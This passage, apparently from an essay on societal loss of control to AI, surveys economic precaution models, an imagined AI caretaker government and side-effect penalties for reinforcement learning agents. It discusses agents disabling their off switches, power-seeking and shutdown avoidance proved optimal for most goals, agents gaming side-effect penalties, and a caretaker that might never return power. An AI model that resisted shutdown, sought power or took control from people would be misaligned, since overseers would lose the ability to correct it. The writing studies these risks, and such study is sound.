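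An example with invented numbers shows how much η matters. Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and AI produces 110, but after a disaster AI would also do 165 of damage a year. The old technology improves by 1% a year and AI by 2%, the discount rate is 5% and λ is 5%. If η is 50%, the planner should adopt AI only when the chance of disaster is below about 9%. If η is 10%, the limit is about 46%. Faster progress in AI lowers the limit because damage grows with the technology's capabilities. If AI improves by 4% a year and η is 50%, the limit is 5%.

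In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The planner therefore introduces the technology first in the sectors where damage would be smallest, then gradually in others. In an invented example, a planner who starts with a 30% chance of disaster would put it at about 21% after ten quiet years. Unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes can correct this. Where such taxes aren't feasible, a government can improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

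In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner would learn just as fast if nobody used AI. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning from use. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything by delaying all adoption.

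The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table's results come from maximising Gans's payoffs directly, because two of the cut-offs printed in his January 2024 manuscript don't follow from those payoffs.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best adoption now if people can undo it | Best adoption now if they can't |
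|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full |
| 25% | full | 78% |
| 35% | full | 46% |
| 40% | full | none |
| 50% | none | none |

Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below a third. When adoption is reversible, a planner who puts the chance at 40% should still adopt fully, because finding out whether AI is harmful is worth risking one bad period. When adoption is irreversible, the same planner shouldn't adopt at all. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility favours caution, but disagrees with them about what people learn while they are being cautious.

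This disagreement matters for proposals to pause AI development, such as the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of Gans's argument, the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it. Researchers can study some dangers in a laboratory, such as whether a system will help someone write malicious software, but they probably can't learn that way how a ministry changes after ten years of relying on AI advice.

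Real societies learn in both ways, which strengthens the case for small trials that people can stop. Governments can combine such trials with firm limits on wider use, and raise those limits only after people have looked for harm. A regulator who only waits for companies to report problems may learn very little.

Both models treat a lack of observed harm as evidence of safety, which is doubtful when the possible harm is a loss of steering capacity. That capacity includes noticing where society is heading, and AI may weaken it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people think an AI-run administration has a 30% chance of being harmful. If they would notice the harm within a year half the time, a year in which they notice none should lower their estimate to about 18%. If relying on the system has cut their chance of noticing to 10%, such a year should lower it only to about 28%. People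 who don't realise that they have become worse at noticing harm will trust the system too much, and each further year without observed harm will make them more confident.

*Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) finds that the best carbon price should grow faster than the economy while past warming is too small to show how much damage warming does. Once warming is large enough to show this, the price should grow more slowly. The absence of visible damage is reassuring only if there has been enough exposure for damage to appear and, in the case of AI, if people would still be able to see it.

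### The irreversible costs of delay

Opponents of precaution can argue that delaying AI is irreversible too. If delay means an AI system finds a treatment a year later, the patients who die in that year are a permanent loss. Rules can also discourage inventors before anyone knows whether the rules are needed. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

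These losses are real, and an option-value calculation has to count them against waiting. But a permanent loss during the delay differs from losing the ability to end the delay. A government that postpones an AI medical service for a year can usually introduce it the following year. If it introduces the service and closes the medical schools, it may be unable to return to human doctors for a decade or more. The option-value argument doesn't make flexibility more important than lives, so the deaths during the delay may still outweigh the lost flexibility.

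Pindyck's explanation helps show when this asymmetry holds. In his climate example, regulation is the large sunk commitment, and waiting only adds one more year of pollution. If a country hands over authority to AI in a single irrevocable step, the hand-over is the large commitment, so the same reasoning favours postponing it. If reliance on AI accumulates gradually, as pollution does, the large commitment may be a permanent treaty or ban, and the reasoning then favours waiting to regulate. Governments can weaken the case for waiting by making restrictions temporary and easy to repeal.

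Delay can also remove later choices. A country that waits may permanently lose a trade or military advantage to its rivals, and a ban may create agencies and interests that resist lifting it after the danger has passed. In such cases, people may have less steering capacity after refusing AI than after adopting it carefully. Precaution also needs cooperation. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when there is a global pollution problem. AI developers face competition both between companies and between countries.

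### Precaution and the three definitions

Climate change wasn't caused by AI, but it is a useful test because its physical effects will outlast any government. Under the outcome definition, a warming world would be misaligned to the extent that people want less warming than they are getting. Suppose L is humanity's ability to carry out emission cuts that most people want. If countries can't cooperate well enough to make those cuts, the current-control definition applies as well. The irreversibility definition applies only if they also have little chance of learning to cooperate within the period T at an acceptable cost. Whether it applies doesn't depend on the thousands of years that carbon dioxide will remain in the air.

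In Acemoglu and Lensman's model economy, none of the three definitions applies before the disaster, because people are richer and any sector can still switch back. Afterwards, people in the stuck sectors have lost both what they want and the power to leave, so all three definitions apply to those sectors for suitable choices of L, T and c. Yet the planner should have been limiting adoption all along. With the invented values of 50% for η and 30% for the chance of disaster, adopting AI was a mistake even though nothing that any definition counts as misalignment had happened. The definitions don't capture this mistake because they describe a condition that a society is already in, while precaution is a rule for acting on risks.

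Precaution could still help people apply the irreversibility definition when their evidence is poor. Suppose experts put the chance of regaining lost steering capacity within 20 years between 2% and 40%, and the definition's threshold, e, is 5%. A government needn't settle that dispute before it starts protecting courts, skills and paper records. Principle 15 supports such measures if they are cost-effective. But the government shouldn't declare the society misaligned merely because the lowest estimate is below 5%, since people might well have reversed the loss soon anyway.

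Precaution also can't supply the values of L, T, c or e. If a definition took them from the best precautionary policy, whether a society counted as misaligned would depend on its attitude to risk. Two societies could use the same AI systems and have the same chance of regaining control, yet only the more risk-averse one might count as misaligned. The problem is worse because, as Gollier and colleagues found, greater risk aversion sometimes calls for less precaution. Attitudes to risk affect how much a society should give up to keep control of its affairs, but they don't change whether it has lost that control or how likely it is to regain it.

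## A trustworthy caretaker: does control matter only because it allows correction?

The planners in economists' models of dams and carbon taxes are unsure how large the costs and benefits will be, but they know what to count as a cost or a benefit. People choosing a long-term future for humanity may not even know that. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that this deeper uncertainty is a reason to preserve humanity's ability to steer its future. On this argument, control is valuable because it lets people correct mistakes, including mistakes about what is worth wanting. To test whether control is valuable for any other reason, we can imagine a ruler that makes no mistakes.

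### Being unsure what to want

Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat of premature extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part covers futures in which humanity survives with very advanced technology but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have, and cannot correct this. People may choose such a future without recognising it. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked best at the time but was badly flawed.

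In a section called "Keeping our options alive", he concludes that if people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He wants humanity to reach a state with much better knowledge and judgment, better global coordination, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. Coordination and resources increase what people can do. Better judgment helps them predict where each choice leads, and uncorrupted values make them more likely to choose well.

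Steering capacity covers only part of this list, because a society can have full steering capacity and still judge poorly which changes are worth making. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its biology. His argument therefore favours leaving the future to whoever will recognise value best. It gives people a reason to keep control only if they expect to recognise value better than the AI systems that would replace them.

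### What a menu is worth

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gives a precise account of why someone might want to keep options open. He studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. They never think a menu worse than a smaller one contained in it, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that people with such preferences behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. One way to write the value of a menu M is

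V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability that a person's later tastes will be s, and u(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with those tastes. The maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people must decide whether to commit their descendants to a small civilisation on Earth, commit them to settling space, or leave both possible. There is a 60% chance that the descendants will prefer Earth and a 40% chance that they will prefer space. Getting what they prefer is worth 10. Space is worth 2 to those who prefer Earth, and Earth is worth nothing to those who prefer space. Committing to Earth is then worth 6, committing to space is worth 5.2, and leaving both possible is worth 10. If people already knew that their descendants would prefer Earth, committing to Earth would also be worth 10, and keeping space possible would add nothing. On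 this account, a set of options is worth more than its best option only to someone who is unsure what they will later want.

Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. This fits Bostrom's view that people may not yet be able to imagine the best ends available to them. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model and allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. People who expect to be tempted may do better with a shorter menu, so having more options may not always help.

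Kreps's "as if" result is compatible with more than one motive for keeping options open. Someone who liked having options for their own sake, and simply counted them, would rank menus in the same order as someone who thought each item equally likely to be the only one they would want. So if people give something up to keep control, we can't tell from their choices alone whether they expect to learn something or value control in itself. To separate the two motives, we have to remove the uncertainty and see whether any reason to keep control remains.

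### When the option is missing

Some people use option value to argue for preventing human extinction. They say that if we don't know whether the future will be good, we should keep civilisation going, because our descendants can end it later but nobody can restart it. Winston, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. In a future so terrible that ending it would be best, the inhabitants would probably lack the ability or the will to reflect and act together, because with both they would probably have kept it from becoming so terrible.

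Winston quotes several writers who make similar points. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. Lukas Gloor observes that leaving the decision to our descendants helps only if wise and altruistic people are in charge, and in that case most of the bad futures have already been avoided. But Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important.

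The hand-over illustration shows how much this objection can matter. Keeping control there had an option value of 45q, where q was the probability that people act on bad news. Suppose people could and would change course in 95% of good futures but only 10% of bad ones. With a 30% chance of a bad future, the average is about 70%, and using it for q gives an option value of about 31. The correct value is 4.5, because only the bad futures need correcting, so q should be 10%.

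However, people can survive without being able to steer anything, which is why survival provides so little option value in the worst futures. If they keep their steering capacity, they have the ability that Winston says would be missing, so this half of the objection is a reason to protect that capacity. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Winston also quotes, notes that futures with enormous suffering tend to be ones in which typical human values no longer control what happens.

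The half about people's will is harder to answer. People can have steering capacity without wanting to correct anything. One reader of Winston's article commented that even a reflective, human-controlled future could be terrible, because people might endorse harsh retribution or severe punishment for those who disagree with them. Suppose people in a bad future have a 20% chance of being able to change course and, if able, a 50% chance of wanting to, so q is 10%. If their chance of being able rises to 90%, the option value rises from 4.5 to about 20. If their chance of wanting to is only 5%, the same improvement raises the option value from about 0.5 to about 2.

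Another reader pointed out that keeping options open also has "option disvalue", since people may use them badly. In the hand-over illustration, if people had a 5% chance of rejecting an AI government that would have ruled well, they would lose 3.5 on average. Winston's objection thus weakens the argument for preserving steering capacity much less than the argument for survival, but the strength of both arguments depends on people's judgment and values. Bostrom's conditions allow for this. A government that protected people's power to decide but neglected their education and access to honest information would lose much of the value of the option.

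### Two hundred years of good government

Suppose people hand their government over to an AI caretaker for 200 years. It keeps the peace, improves medicine and leaves them free to run their private lives. Nobody can dismiss or overrule it during its term. At the end, it is certain to return power to people as able to govern as those who gave it up.

People still lose some option value, because they have to wait to correct anything the caretaker overlooks. Suppose they have a 1% chance each year of making one important discovery that the caretaker would ignore, and that acting on it would be worth 1 unit a year from then on. If they governed themselves and acted at once, they would benefit for about 114 of the 200 years on average. Under the caretaker, they get none of that benefit until it leaves. This may be a serious loss to the people who live and die in the meantime, but it is tiny on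 Bostrom's timescale, because he considers billions of years and calls even a delay of several million "brief".

Now suppose people know all the relevant facts and are right about what they want, and the caretaker does exactly what they would have done. They have nothing left to discover, so they lose no option value by giving up control. In Kreps's terms, the caretaker gives them the item they would always have chosen from the menu. If option value were the only reason to keep control, people would have no reason to object even if the caretaker ruled forever.

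No real society could be sure it was in this position. Bostrom's genie is dangerous because people can all agree on a future and still be wrong, and a society that wrongly believed it had nothing left to learn would give up an option it badly needed. The case is therefore a poor guide to policy, but it is a useful test because it removes every reason for keeping control that option value can explain.

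Option value matters much more if people still have things to learn and the caretaker might not return power. Suppose people would otherwise govern themselves for 10,000 years, and being able to correct mistakes is worth 1 unit in each year. They would lose 200 units during a 200-year caretaker term. A 5% chance that the caretaker never leaves adds an expected loss of 5% of the remaining 9,800 units, or 490. With these invented numbers, any chance above about 2% adds a larger expected loss than the 200-year term.

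Finally, suppose that people can dismiss the caretaker at any time by a majority vote but are content and never do. They still have their steering capacity, and as long as they would notice a serious mistake and act on it, they lose no option value. Their lives may be exactly like those of people whose caretaker can't be dismissed, with the same laws, health and events for 200 years. If there is also nothing left to learn and one society is still worse off, the reason has to be something other than how well people live or what they might need to correct.

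### Living at someone else's discretion

Pettit (2026) gives a reason of this kind in *Domination and Subordination*. He defends republicanism, a tradition going back to ancient Rome that treats freedom as independence from a master. On his account, one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in choices that are important for living well in their society. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving someone about it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even if they say what they like and are never fired for it, because they speak only with the employer's permission.

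Pettit separates two grounds for concern about such power. People may worry that the employer will use it, and this worry should rise and fall with the probability that the employer will. They may also object to being under the employer's power at all, and this objection remains however unlikely its use becomes. People under the caretaker can make the second objection even when there is nothing left to learn. The caretaker's certain departure doesn't fully answer it. If the caretaker could stay but never would, people still depend on its will to get power back. If a mechanism outside its control removes it after 200 years, they no longer depend on its will for that, but they do for everything it decides before then.

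The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a closer parallel, a colony whose imperial ruler mostly leaves it alone. After a successful revolt, the new government passes more laws and interferes more than the empire did. If freedom is the absence of interference, the colonists have become less free. Republicans say they have become freer, because the empire could have imposed whatever it liked. In their view, people should try to make a ruler less of a master, not merely a kinder one. A working power to dismiss an AI caretaker would do this, but training it to be benevolent would not.

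Delegation by itself is compatible with this view. In an example of Pettit's that the encyclopedia repeats, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob doesn't dominate her, because he has to answer to her for how he uses them. A caretaker that people can dismiss on reasonable notice resembles Bob, but if the notice period were 200 years, the people who handed over control would die before they could get it back.

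According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination (2018), philosophers disagree about who or what can dominate, and whether merely holding power is enough. Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, is more concerned with subordination, or ranking below another person. Only individual human beings can subordinate anyone in this sense, and a powerful person can avoid doing so by declining to use or welcome the power. Kolodny would therefore have less to object to in an AI caretaker than in an equally good human ruler who enjoyed being above everyone. He accepts that being under an alien power may be objectionable, but finds being someone's inferior more clearly so.

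Pettit's account also fits the caretaker better than it fits structural misalignment. For Pettit, a dominating agent must exist and know that it has the power to interfere. The mere possibility that several agents might combine against someone isn't domination. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer as a group only if each knows that the others would back them up. The caretaker is a single agent, whereas the AI systems behind structural misalignment may not know their combined effect. People could then lose steering capacity without anyone dominating them. Pettit would still want the state to act. His example is new technology that makes hard-earned skills redundant, which harms people without anyone intending it and can leave them open to domination by others. But if domination were the only thing wrong with losing control, some of the losses that structural misalignment covers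 wouldn't be wrong in themselves.

### Freedom for its own sake

Ian Carter (2007), in *The independent value of freedom*, first published in 1995, defends a different reason to care about control, which is that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things people are free to do. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, sets out the case for this claim before attacking it. Vasilij lives happily as a Communist in Moscow in the 1970s, where the dictatorship allows him to be nothing else. Rose is an equally happy Communist in New York, where she could have been many other things. Both get what they want, but Rose plausibly has the better life. If so, the difference must be her freedom. Like Vasilij, a society that can't dismiss its caretaker lacks this freedom, even if it is happy.

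Part of this reaction may still come from option value, since Rose might change her mind about Communism and could then act on it. A common argument for valuing freedom in general is that nobody can predict what people will do with it, but this argument no longer applies when there is nothing left to learn. Carter's claim is relevant here only if freedom still has some value in that case.

Pellegrino replies that the claim has absurd results. He describes Ludwig, a gifted pianist who never chose music, and Wolfgang, who freely moved from one bizarre venture to another and ended up with a pointless life. If freedom determined which life was better, Wolfgang's would be. Any set of options that includes something valuable would also be worse than a large enough set of worthless ones.

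These results don't follow if freedom is one value among several and extra options add less and less. A defender of Carter can then say that Rose's life is better than Vasilij's and that Ludwig's is much better than Wolfgang's. But if freedom adds only a limited amount to a life, a caretaker could in principle make up for its loss by governing better than people would have governed themselves.

Pellegrino's own view is that freedom has no value in itself but makes other values possible, because some actions are valuable only when people perform them freely. On this view, people also lose something under the caretaker. If it imposes peace, they benefit, but the peace isn't their achievement as it would be if they had negotiated it. They would lose this even if nobody ever learned anything new, so option value doesn't account for the loss.

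### Taking part in government

Some writers think that not governing is itself a loss. The encyclopedia's article on republicanism associates Hannah Arendt and J. G. A. Pocock with the idea that active participation in politics is a valuable part of a good human life. Pettit and others treat participation mainly as a way to protect freedom. The two views disagree about the caretaker that people could dismiss but never do. If people share the power of dismissal equally and can really use it, nobody dominates them. But on Arendt's view their lives still lack something important, because they spend 200 years without debating a budget or serving in a parliament.

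Critics say that large modern societies can't recreate the public life of a Greek city, and that their citizens disagree about what makes a life good. Many people in today's democracies take little part in government beyond voting, so a caretaker would take less from them than from an ancient Athenian. If participation is the reason to keep control, it is also a reason to change existing democracies.

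Bostrom quotes another view, from the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project. For Adams, how human history unfolds matters, beyond how well people live at any given time. On this view, building a good government and being given an identical one would be different histories. But Adams's project also includes science, art and raising children, which could all continue under the caretaker, so two centuries without self-government would interrupt only part of it.

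The table shows what people lose in each version of the story.

| Version of the caretaker | Loss of option value | Domination | Fewer collective options | No part in governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to return power after 200 years | some, until it leaves | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with nothing left to learn | none | yes | yes | yes |
| May never return power | much more | yes | yes | yes |
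| People can dismiss it but never do | none, if they would notice mistakes and act | no, if they share the power equally | few or none | yes |

### The instrumentalist reply

Someone who values control only for its results can deny that anything is wrong when there is nothing left to learn. Several philosophers, including Carter, have argued that non-domination is just security against interference. Carter and Pettit are the two main defenders of freedom here, but they disagree about what the caretaker takes away. Carter thinks people lose options, such as choosing a different government. Pettit thinks they also come under a master, even if the master never interferes. If Carter is right about domination, a perfectly reliable caretaker gives people all the security that Pettit could want.

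An instrumentalist can also explain why the caretaker seems objectionable. Real masters have moods, and when they die their slaves can pass to crueller heirs. People therefore have good reason to fear dependence, and may still fear it after a philosopher tells them there is no danger. The stock examples are also poor evidence because, as Jake Zuehl remarks in a line Pettit quotes, the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". They are wrong for many reasons at once, so we can't tell which reason produces people's reaction to a slave with a kind master.

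The two caretakers make a cleaner comparison because everything that happens to people is the same under both, and only the power to dismiss the caretaker differs. An instrumentalist should be indifferent between them and should give up that power for any benefit, even slightly better weather. People who would refuse may value control in itself, or they may be unable to believe that there is nothing left to learn, in which case they are still protecting an option. It would be hard to distinguish these reasons with a survey.

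Pettit describes people who learn only afterwards that someone had power over them for a time. They can truly say they weren't fully free, even though nothing happened and the danger is over. Suppose that in year 201, after the caretaker's term has ended, people have a complete record showing that it made no mistakes and could not have made any. If they still object to its rule over their grandparents, their objection can't be about a risk or a missed correction. An instrumentalist has to call the objection confused. That position is consistent, but it dismisses a complaint that former colonies have made about even their mildest rulers, and republicans have reason to want more than an explanation of how the feeling arose.

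### How much option value can explain

The share of the case for control that option value explains depends on how much people have left to learn. In the example with the 1% yearly chance of a discovery, the caretaker's term deprived people of corrections worth about 114. If governing themselves is also worth 0.1 a year for its own sake, they lose another 20, and option value accounts for about 85% of the total loss. If self-government is worth 1 a year, option value accounts for about 36%. If people have nothing left to learn, option value accounts for none of the loss. Nobody has measured what self-government is worth in itself, so any percentage for a real society would be a guess.

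People don't yet know how AI systems would govern over centuries, whether those systems would return power, or which long-term aims are best. Given this uncertainty, option value is enough to justify refusing an irrevocable hand-over, even for someone who rejects everything Pettit, Carter and Arendt say about freedom. Option value gives a much weaker objection to a short period of good AI government that is sure to end. It also doesn't explain why people should hold the power of correction if an AI system would use it better. To insist on human control in that case, one must argue that control is valuable in itself or give a reason to doubt that people could ever reliably identify such a system.

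If self-government has value in itself, losing it forever is worse than losing it for 200 years. So the badness of permanent loss doesn't show that control matters only because it allows correction. The two views differ most about losses that people will certainly recover from. On an option-value view, such a loss matters little when there is little to learn, but it can still be serious if control matters for its own sake.

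### How the definitions classify the caretaker

Under the outcome definition, a society with a good caretaker isn't misaligned unless its people want to govern themselves. Under the current-control definition, it is misaligned for the whole 200 years if L requires that people can replace their government. But if they can dismiss the caretaker, the society isn't misaligned under either the current-control or the irreversibility definition, because steering capacity counts even when unused. Arendt's complaint about a people who never take part in government is then not about misalignment under either of these definitions.

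If people can't dismiss the caretaker, whether the society is misaligned under the irreversibility definition depends on T. If T is 20 years and power is certain to return to people in year 200, the society is misaligned until year 180, because people have no chance of regaining control within 20 years. After that it isn't misaligned, although the caretaker governs exactly as before. If T is 200 years, the society is never misaligned. Even if there is a 5% chance that the caretaker will stay forever, the society isn't misaligned at the start, because people have a 95% chance of regaining control within T. In the 10,000-year example, that 5% chance accounted for a larger expected loss than the entire term.

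These classifications stay the same even when there is nothing left to learn. With T at 20 years, the irreversibility definition still counts the society as misaligned for the first 180 years, although losing control doesn't reduce option value. Someone who defends the definition solely because control allows correction would have to treat that classification as a false alarm. Someone who thinks control also matters in itself can accept it for those years, but will ask why the misalignment ends in year 180, when people will be living under the caretaker for another 20 years.

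## Software agents penalised for closing off options

Designers of software agents often specify an agent's goal badly and correct it later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that the correction may come too late. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, correcting its goal won't repair the equipment. AI researchers have tried to prevent such losses by giving agents a numerical penalty for closing off options. This requires them to specify exactly which losses count, and anyone who defines misalignment by irreversibility has to do the same.

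### A box in a corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of reinforcement learning agents on small boards divided into squares. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In one test, a box stands between the agent and a goal square. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. It can push the box but can't pull it. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can never get behind the box to push it out. On a route two steps longer, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

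The reward ignores the box, so the quick route earns 45 points and the detour 43. The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, which deducted 10 points for leaving the box in a corner. On that score the quick route is worth 35 and the detour still 43, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test. Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent learning programs. Both learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden scores in tests like this one. The researchers expected this, because neither program could take the hidden scores into account.

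### Counting what the agent can still reach

Penalising the agent when it can no longer return to the starting position doesn't work even on the small board, because both routes are irreversible. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the agent then ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. The agent receives the full penalty on either route, so it still takes the quicker one.

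Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that such a penalty would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Sunstein's warning that almost every act is irreversible in some respect describes the same difficulty. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

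Here s is the present state of the board, and s′ is a baseline state. N is the number of possible states, and the sum covers each state x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. In another version, R also falls with the number of steps needed, so a state that is slow to reach counts as partly lost. Taking the maximum with 0 means only losses count. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

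Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board has 100 possible states and the agent starts out able to reach all of them. Pushing the box to the right puts 30 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.3. Pushing it into the corner puts 80 out of reach, including every state in which the box is anywhere else, for a penalty of 0.8. If the penalty applies once, when the agent moves the box, the detour is worth 43 − 0.3β and the quick route 45 − 0.8β, so the detour is better whenever β is above 4. Under the simpler penalty, the two routes are worth 43 − β and 45 − β, so the quick route is better by 2 for any β.

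Because the agent weighs the penalty against its reward, it can still take irreversible actions that its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which involves breaking eggs and so would be ruled out by a flat ban on irreversible actions.

In the experiments, agents with the relative reachability penalty did almost as well as possible in the box test, while agents with the simpler penalty always did as badly as agents with no penalty. The agents were small learning programs that could explore a whole board, so the results show that the measure ranks simple cases correctly but are weak evidence about agents that work on the open internet.

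### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline s′ is the starting state, the penalty covers every irreversible change, including those that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agents took the dish off the belt, although this had nothing to do with their task. They prevented a change that the customer wanted and that would have happened without them.

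A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer then gets to eat, but this baseline caused a different problem in another test. Agents earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Since the vase would have broken without them, an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline, and several versions of the penalty continued to penalise them for it. Agents under those versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

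Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both faults, because the agent is penalised for an action only once. The comparison has to include later effects, since a vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt may break several steps later. Even then, doing nothing can be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it.

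### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measured lost options by their effect on goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

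R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the main reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale prevents the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result.

The table applies this to the box, with three auxiliary goals and invented values.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push right | Push into corner |
|---|---|---|---|
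| Have the box in its first square | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Have the box by the right-hand wall | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Have the agent beyond the box | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The scale is 30, so the scaled penalties are 0.1 and 0.7. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the agent loses about 0.07 by pushing right and 0.47 by pushing into the corner. In this version reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and arriving two steps later reduces that by less than 0.01, so the agent takes the detour.

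The experiments used random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The designers didn't need to know the correct goal, because an agent that remained able to pursue arbitrary goals usually remained able to pursue the correct one. Kreps's menus are valuable for a similar reason.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can pursue almost every goal better than one that people have shut down, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't deter it. Turner and colleagues tested the off-switch problem along with the box and three others, and an agent using their full method passed all five tests. The agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, when it used relative reachability in the form they tested, and when it used a simpler version of their own method that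 didn't look far enough ahead.

Krakovna and colleagues warn, however, that penalising gains can prevent an agent from making desirable changes. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ while the system is running and guarantees limits on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

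### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used the same idea to define power. An agent has power in a state if it could do well from there under many different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over goals, each of which assigns a reward to every state. V(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent could get under a goal, starting from s. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when later rewards count for more. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

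If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The difference, 1/6, equals the option value that the economists' formula gives for the same choice.

Turner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an agent's power can change when it takes a reversible step. If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01 for one step and 0.2 for 20 steps, each of them reversible. With γ at 0.5, even one reversible step could change power by as much as 0.5.

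This result helps explain how the rival definitions of misalignment are related. If we measured a society's steering capacity this way and gave later years nearly full weight, a loss that people could certainly reverse next year would barely lower the measure, much as it would barely count under the irreversibility definition. If we gave later years little weight, the measure would be closer to one of present control. The discount factor therefore partly serves the same purpose as the recovery period T, and researchers have to choose it just as deliberately.

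The paper's main result is that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its own options open and avoid shutdown. The proof covers agents that act perfectly in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when such agents would take power from others. But an agent that resists shutdown to preserve its own options takes away its designers' option to turn it off.

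### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let people stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's purpose is to benefit her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

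Suppose she knows U and chooses correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she gets max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must then be true on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

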